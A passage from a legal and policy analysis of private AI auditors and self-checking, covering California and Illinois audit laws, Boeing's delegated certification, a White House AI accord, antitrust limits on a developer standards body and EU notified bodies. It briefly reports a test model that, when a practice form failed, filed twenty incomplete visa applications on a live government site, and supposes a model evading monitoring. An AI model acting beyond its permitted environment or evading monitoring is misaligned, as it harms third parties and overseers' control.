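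Failing to meet a standard under the Act does not by itself make anyone liable. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a company's model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues for negligence. The company could show the jury a favourable audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The hospital could reply that the auditor never tested for that kind of attack, and the jury would weigh both.

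This clause covers audits under an identified standard, whether or not a designated IVO performed them. Designation may make an auditor more credible in court, but the Act does not give an IVO's opinion any special legal weight. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the phrase "identified standards" is undefined and could make companies feel they have to buy voluntary audits. The first part of the objection is sound, because the Act tells the agency to identify existing standards while it develops criteria for evaluators but leaves unclear whether every standard on that list would count in a lawsuit.

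After *Halleck*, designation alone is unlikely to make an IVO a state actor, especially because an IVO cannot order a developer to do anything or stop it from releasing a model. But when the agency refuses or withdraws a designation, that decision is an act of the state of California, and the evaluator could challenge it as state action.

Fathom, which sponsored earlier versions of the bill, predicted that companies verified by an IVO would have a market advantage. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework would help businesses see which assessors were available, and called it the first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said that it would prefer a federal requirement but that California's laws were a step in the right direction.

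### The liability shield that California dropped

The 2025 version offered developers a much stronger incentive. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2025 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", the forerunners of IVOs. Each would have written its own plan for auditing AI developers and certified models and applications whose makers had taken "heightened care". If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

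The defence covered both the developer of a certified model and businesses that used it. The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, however careless either had been.

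That would have given a private body a power that ordinarily only a legislature or a court has, the power to take away an injured person's claim. Injured people normally have a right to ask a court whether a defendant took reasonable care. The certificate would have settled that question in advance, even for people who had no part in the certification and might not have known about it. Under the enacted law, an evaluator gives evidence that a jury may reject.

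The Attorney General also would not have had much control over the certificates. The bill prohibited the Attorney General from modifying an organisation's plan and provided no review of individual certificates. The Attorney General could revoke a designation, for instance after a certified model had already caused significant harm. Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, pointed out that a developer could remain protected while the Attorney General was taking steps to remove its certifier.

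The committee warned in its analysis that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards, and that certified companies would have less reason to keep looking for new dangers. It also reported that Fathom, then the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, replied that AI was changing too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could write better standards while remaining accountable to government leaders. This is a reasonable argument for using private expertise, but it does not explain why the experts' approval should defeat an injured person's claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, noted that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good private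 standard.

The shield disappeared in stages:

1. **March 2025.** Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct.
2. **May 2025.** After the committee's objections, McNerney replaces the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care. It no longer protects businesses that merely use the model.
3. **January 2026.** The presumption is gone. A state commission replaces the Attorney General as the designating authority, but IVOs still certify and decertify models.
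4. **July 2026.** Certification has gone too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposes the words "relevant to, but not conclusive of".
5. **August 2026.** The legislature drops the commission, gives the work to the Government Operations Agency and passes the bill.

The May 2025 presumption was already weak. A plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway. The change in May therefore removed most of the legal protection. Later analyses can be misleading because their notes on court costs, even in August 2026, still describe a presumption that the bill no longer contained.

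### State constitutions and private power

Most state constitutions have their own separation of powers, and some state courts use it to limit private bodies more strictly than *Consumers' Research* does under federal law.

The best-known state case on delegating public power to private bodies is *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997). It concerned a private foundation, run by cotton growers, that could charge other growers for a campaign against an insect pest. The Texas Supreme Court held that private delegations deserve closer scrutiny than delegations to public agencies, and it struck this one down. Its eight-factor test includes whether a public body can meaningfully review the private body's actions, whether the people affected have a voice in its decisions, whether the private body has a financial stake, and whether it has any special qualifications for the job.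 An AI certifier with excellent staff and agency oversight could still do badly on the financial factor if the developers it certified were paying it.

California's courts ask whether the legislature made the basic policy choices itself and provided safeguards against abuse. In *Bayside Timber v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), a state appeals court struck down a forestry law that in effect let timber owners and operators write the logging rules. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have faced a serious challenge under this test. It required the Attorney General to look for "acceptable mitigation of risk" but left private organisations to decide what was acceptable, and the three advocacy groups had complained that it gave too little direction. The enacted law is much safer from such a challenge because it delegates so little.

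### California's registry and Illinois's compulsory audits

California's second law, AB 1405, concerns compliance auditors. According to the official digest of the enacted version, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registration therefore works as a licence for these audits, while designation under SB 813 is optional. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results would not normally need to register, because the test does not examine controls required by state law.

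Registered auditors must give the agency information about themselves, pay an annual fee and show their registration number in advertisements. They must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Certified accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

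California built this system before requiring anyone to use it. The Assembly committee listed several bills that had proposed compulsory AI audits, including an early draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, but none had become law with that requirement. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was that no framework existed for deciding who could audit and by what standards.

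Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in Chicago on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026), who photographed the ceremony for Capitol News Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the same date, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

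The law applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses the auditor and must give it all the material it reasonably needs.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency may see the report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website. According to Latham & Watkins, only the Attorney General can enforce the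 law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Although the audit is compulsory, an Illinois auditor would probably still count as private under *Blum*, because the state does not dictate its opinion. A damaging report leads to penalties only if the Attorney General brings a case. The weak point is the requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If the business groups in California are right that few of these exist yet for AI, the auditors themselves will largely decide what a good audit is in the first years.

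| Law | Duty or choice | Who picks the auditor | Who receives the findings | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Developers may hire an IVO | The client | The client; the state gets a yearly report about the IVO | The IVO can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Compliance auditors must register from 2029 | The client | The client | The auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the Attorney General |
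| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer, with access for two state offices and a public summary | The developer can face penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Connecticut has taken a more tentative approach, a pilot programme under its SB 5, while Ohio legislators have had an IVO bill, HB 628, before them. TechNet, a technology trade group, cited both when it opposed California's SB 813, arguing that developers could face conflicting and even technically incompatible "best practices" in different states. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois could also end up setting the standard for other states, since a developer that has paid for one thorough audit has a strong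 reason to offer it elsewhere.

### Who should pay the auditor?

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but prohibits any payment that depends on the result. The version dated 24 August 2026 was stricter, defining an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company under assessment. Two days later, the legislature had removed the word "financial" and added the permission to accept payment. AB 1405 also became looser. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the digest of the final law mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

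A ban on result-dependent fees prevents the most blatant deals, in which a company pays an auditor more for a favorable result. It doesn't address the more ordinary risk that an auditor who reports unfavorable findings will lose next year's contract.

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

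The usual system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The average effect was modest, but it shows that honest audits can change companies' behaviour as well as inform regulators.

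The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It also relied on a second technician being able to check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. AI evaluations are harder to check, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. And random assignment works better with many auditors than with the handful now able to examine a frontier model. Even so, the results are a strong reason to doubt that California's rule on fees is enough. They also bear directly on Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors much as the Gujarat plants did.

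California could borrow parts of the design without new legislation. The Act's criteria are a minimum, so the agency could favour IVOs that limit how much of their income comes from any one developer, or that let another evaluator repeat a sample of their tests. Paying evaluators centrally would require a source of funding. Anthropic's proposals for a federal law, which the Assembly committee quotes, include government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any single developer.

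A more radical idea is to make developers buy liability insurance and leave the checking to the insurer. The insurer would have reason to check carefully because it would lose its own money if it overlooked a danger, and it could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. In *Post-Enron Reform*, Ronen (2002) proposed a similar scheme for company accounts, in which a company would insure its shareholders against misstatements and the insurer would hire the auditor. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues for compulsory insurance as part of a stricter liability regime for AI.

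Insurance works less well for the worst risks. An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that limit or a thousand times. It has no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. To address uninsurable harm, Weil would have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger disaster could easily have happened. The insurer also pays only if the developer is liable, so a liability shield like the one in the 2025 bill would remove most of its reason to inspect.

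Compulsory insurance would also raise the question of private power. If only two or three insurers were willing to cover frontier models, their refusal to insure a developer could keep it out of the market as effectively as a regulator's refusal, and they would not have to publish their reasons. Insurance has been compulsory in the American nuclear industry since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress capped the operators' liability because private insurers could not cover the worst accidents, and a federal agency still licenses and inspects the reactors.

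## What binds AI companies that check their own safety?

Until the state laws on auditors take full effect, the companies that build AI models will continue to do most of the safety testing themselves. Testing its own product does not give a company public status. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve a new car model before it goes on sale. EU law lets the makers of many products do much the same. If a carmaker's certificate is false, the government can order a recall and seek penalties, but the testing is still private work done by private employees. The same is true of testing at an AI developer, even one organised as a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public aim as well as profit.

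A company's legal position changes when the government authorises it to make an official decision, because its employee's signature counts as the government's. No American AI law gives developers that power over their own models. Aircraft makers have had it over their own aircraft for years, and two crashes led officials to scrutinise closely how they used it.

### How Boeing approves parts of its own aircraft

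By statute, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may let a qualified private person do the testing and inspection needed to certify an aircraft design, and issue the certificate. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time, and anyone affected by a delegate's action can ask the FAA to reconsider it. Those controls make the arrangement much easier to defend under the private nondelegation doctrine than the horseracing authority's powers.

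For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers as its delegates. A rule adopted in 2005 let it authorise an organisation instead. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who check whether parts of a design meet FAA requirements. Their findings have the same effect as an FAA engineer's. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it.

Legally, the unit's members represent the FAA when they make a finding. But Boeing hires them, pays them and decides whether to promote them, and most also do ordinary engineering work for the company. An engineer who refuses to approve a part can therefore delay a project that their own manager has to finish.

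Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found signs of undue pressure on unit members who worked on the MAX. It also found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

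The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey of unit members, in which 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also learned that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several unit members knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the unit's structure did not make its members independent enough.

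Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and that more FAA involvement would not necessarily have produced a safer aircraft. There is good evidence that unit members felt pressure, but it is harder to show that the pressure caused the crashes. Some of what went wrong could have happened under any system in which the regulator depends on the manufacturer for information. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged.

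Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a unit individually and provide advisers whom members can consult directly. The act bars supervisors at airliner manufacturers from giving members conflicting duties and from harassing or threatening them to influence a finding. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

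These changes partly helped. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, though they could still do so through decisions on pay and furloughs. The FAA has also used its power to take work back. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it let the company resume issuing some of them only in September 2025.

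### The four layers of the White House accord

AI developers have promised to check themselves without any such delegation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's new term for AI. The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checks:

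1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
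3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

None of this is legally binding in itself, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also does not specify who may audit, what makes an auditor independent, which methods to use or whether anyone will publish the results. The signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

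Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a company could exploit these gaps. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped to design, and still issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do them. But she is right about the text, since two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

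The second layer most resembles Boeing's unit, but the second layer's members act only for their employer. No regulator approves them, the accord does not forbid managers from pressuring them, and their approval has no official effect. A developer that overruled its own safety team could therefore breach the accord only by failing to fix a problem.

### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

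A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if the public has reason to rely on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

In 2012, for example, the FTC settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let it become public. No statute had required Facebook to make those promises. The company paid no fine then but accepted a 20-year order on its privacy practices, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. Usually the first case ends in an order, and large penalties come only if the company breaks it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*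 (2021), the Supreme Court also closed the FTC's main route for going directly to court to recover consumers' money.

The Cato Institute argues that the accord could work in the same way, letting the FTC punish developers that break their promises while leaving them free to choose their own auditors. Some promises would be much easier to enforce than others. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and might treat the word as boasting.

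The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers. A statement signed at the White House is not an ordinary advertisement, though the signatories wrote that they wanted to build "trust with customers and the public". A later, more specific claim would make a stronger case. For example, a developer might tell business customers that an independent auditor has confirmed that its monitoring catches hacking attempts, when the auditor tested only one of its models. The FTC could rely on that claim without citing the accord.

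Cato also sees a danger in how little the accord specifies about what the government will do in return. Nobody knows whether a favourable audit protects a developer from prosecution, or whether the government might respond to a broken promise with export controls instead of a lawsuit. Politics makes federal enforcement even less predictable. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the White House's AI task force, and since *Slaughter* the President can dismiss FTC commissioners over policy. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, but the President's wishes will partly determine whether it enforces promises made to him.

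State attorneys general and private plaintiffs are not under that influence. Most states have their own laws against deceptive practices, and California's can cover statements well outside ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim over Nike's public statements, including letters to newspapers and universities, about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. No court has ruled on whether the White House accord can support such a claim.

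California's frontier AI law, SB 53, turns some developers' promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The company still writes the framework and does most of the checking, but the Attorney General can now act on a broken promise without showing that it misled a consumer.

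### What the signatories and the task force have done since

Some of the signatories had begun outside assessment before they signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in the embedded evaluators described earlier. The companies first set a common timetable on 3 December, when they met administration officials. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would implement their internal controls, all by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

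Outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates, but the dates come from a White House statement, so a deception claim would be stronger against a company that had repeated the dates to its own customers. Under the timetable, the companies also decide what the minimum standards will contain.

The Super Intelligence Force, which arranged the meeting, has used much stronger language. Trump created it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It faced its first test within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice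 form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents and remedy the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later, it was still only considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It had asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The incident-response practices that three federal agencies published in October are voluntary.

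The White House task force has announced a duty for AI developers but has not shown that one exists in law, and it cannot create a duty for private companies by declaring it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, even during a war, without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An agency could require reports if a statute already gave it that power. Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, and they do not generally require a developer to report an incident that hurt nobody.

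California's SB 53 might not have required a report on the visa applications either. Developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and twenty incomplete forms probably do not qualify.

A developer would still take a risk by ignoring the task force. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, showed that the government has other ways to pressure a company. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Developers may therefore comply with an informal demand, but they could not easily challenge it in court, because it contains no formal decision for a judge to review.

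### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write common rules without waiting for the government. They were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for cooperation on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI then confirmed the talks (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

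The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA. They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

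The new body would resemble FINRA only slightly, because no law would require developers to join. Its enforcement powers are undecided, but without a statute they could come only from contracts with its members, and a developer that disliked the rules could leave. The private nondelegation doctrine would not apply, because the body would exercise no government power.

### Why joint safety rules can break antitrust law

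Antitrust law would apply to the developers' body as it does to any other agreement among competitors. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat technical standards leniently, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. But they normally condemn agreements among competitors on prices or output without hearing a justification.

A shared method for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack would carry fairly little antitrust risk. An agreement not to release a more capable model before a certain date would carry far more, because it looks like a limit on output. The accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this commitment may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating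 to "pace" AI development. The head of Cohere, a smaller developer, has called the planned standards body a "cartel".

Good intentions would not be a complete defence if developers faced an antitrust claim over a shared safety standard. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where public safety was at stake. Developers could still argue that a particular standard improves competition, for example by giving customers reliable information about safety.

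A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices sat on one of the society's committees. He helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on a rival's product, and the company used the letter to win customers. The Supreme Court held the nonprofit society liable, although it had gained nothing. A body whose committees included staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same risk whenever it interpreted a standard in a way that hurt a smaller developer.

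Under a 2004 US law, a standards organisation that follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the government pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case, instead of the usual triple damages. The companies that take part in setting the standards do not get this protection.

Competitors are sometimes immune from antitrust law because they act under a state's authority. This state-action immunity is separate from the question of who is a state actor under the Constitution. The Supreme Court read the immunity narrowly in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The board was a state agency that licensed dentists, but six of its eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competition, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the board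 was not immune. A board controlled by active competitors is immune only if the state has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what the board does.

The developers' body would fail both requirements. No state has adopted a policy of letting AI companies limit competition among themselves, and no state official would supervise the body's decisions. Even a formal state agency needed supervision because dentists controlled it, so a private body run by developers has no plausible claim to immunity.

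The supervisor must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it. The Court said that the mere potential for supervision is not enough. This antitrust requirement is stricter than the private nondelegation doctrine, which a power to reject decisions can satisfy even if it is never used. A scheme could therefore be constitutional and still leave its members open to antitrust suits.

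Encouragement from the White House would not give AI developers antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit official approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out how companies could obtain immunity and these companies had not done so. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Dependable immunity would require an act of Congress, which developers may lobby for together because the Constitution protects joint petitioning.

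### The arguments for and against self-checking

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. The National Law Review defends the accord's approach on this ground, since detailed technical rules written by officials might be obsolete within months. A developer's own staff can also watch a model throughout training and act at once, without negotiating access or waiting for an agency to find experts. METR, by comparison, had only days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

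The visa episode supports part of this case, because Anthropic reported the applications and the State Department did not have to discover them itself. But being able to act quickly is of little use unless someone notices the problem and decides to report it. The model filed the first application in May and the other 19 in August, and Anthropic did not tell the department until October.

Boeing is the stronger warning because several of its employees knew the crucial fact, how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS, and apparently never told the FAA. An AI developer could fail in the same way, for example if its safety team found, a week before a planned release, that a model had evaded monitoring. The team would have the best evidence available and a strong reason to understate it. A board committee might correct this, but only if the team's findings reached the directors intact.

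This is a reason to protect the people who do the checking, not to stop developers from testing their own models, since outside evaluators depend on those tests too. Congress could borrow from the 2020 aviation law without giving developers official power to approve their own models. It could make it illegal for managers to interfere with a safety team's findings, let the team contact a government office directly, and require developers to disclose test results that contradict their safety claims. The accord contains none of these protections, and a company that never signed it does not owe the public even the promises it contains.

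## How does EU law treat private bodies that assess AI?

The European Union also leaves companies to check much of their own AI, but there the law requires the check. The AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI as "high-risk". Before a system for such a use goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's rules on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, usually does the assessment itself. In some cases it must hire a notified body, a certifier authorised by a member state, and cannot lawfully sell the system without that body's certificate.

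The EU's Court of Justice has generally treated certifiers as ordinary businesses, even though they can keep a product off the market. National law can treat them differently, and in Germany the state is liable for some private inspectors' mistakes. The European Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under separate rules.

### Which systems need an outside assessment

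High-risk systems fall into two groups. One covers uses that the Act lists, such as scoring exams, screening job applicants and controlling power supplies. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in nearly all these areas. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

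The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission writes. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

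The other group is AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment covers the AI rules at the same time. Adding AI to a product does not automatically mean that a notified body must assess it. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer apply harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, the manufacturer can still do so, provided that it also applies standards or specifications covering the AI rules.

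None of these rules apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. They generally will not cover a product model already on sale by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If the biometric standards and specifications are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

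Critics think the Act relies too much on self-assessment. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes auditors who have a contract with the company from researchers, journalists and campaign groups who have none, and warns that contracted auditors may cater to their clients. A notified body is closer to a contracted auditor, because the provider chooses and pays it. The paper recommends that the Act give researchers and civil society groups access to models and data. The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the other listed uses without new legislation, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

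### What a notified body must satisfy

Articles 31 to 34 of the AI Act set the conditions for notified bodies. A notified body must have legal personality under the law of a member state, so that others can contract with it and sue it. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. Accenture would probably not qualify to certify an Anthropic product, because the two companies have a joint business group.

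The body needs enough permanent staff with knowledge of AI, data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract with the provider's agreement, but it must have the expertise to judge the subcontractor's work and remains fully responsible for it. Staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities that supervise the body. The body must carry liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability under national law or does the assessment itself.

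These rules are stricter on independence than California's, but the provider still chooses and pays the certifier, as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the assessment. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then keeps the provider under surveillance. It can demand more evidence and tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), a level of access that few evaluators of frontier models have had.

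Each member state has a notifying authority, a public office that authorises and monitors notified bodies. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the Commission can intervene if a member state fails to act on well-founded doubts about a body's competence. Certifiers already authorised under the product safety laws may assess AI in those products now if the authorities have already checked their independence and knowledge of AI, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

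Article 44 limits a certificate to four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, after which the provider needs a new assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. The body must give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available. The Act does not specify who hears the appeal, so it could be a separate panel within the notified body. National law largely determines whether a provider can then go to court, and which one.

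### Is certification an exercise of public power?

The Court of Justice has had to decide whether private bodies in other industries do work that involves "official authority", because member states may exclude such work from the rules that let businesses set up anywhere in the EU. The European Commission (2008) took Portugal to court over its limits on who could open a vehicle inspection centre, which included a minimum share capital and a ban on doing other business. Portugal relied on the official authority exception to defend them.

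In *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (2009), the Court ruled against Portugal, holding that car inspectors did not exercise official authority. Their decision to pass or fail a car merely recorded the result of a technical test, and they worked under direct state supervision and had no coercive powers.

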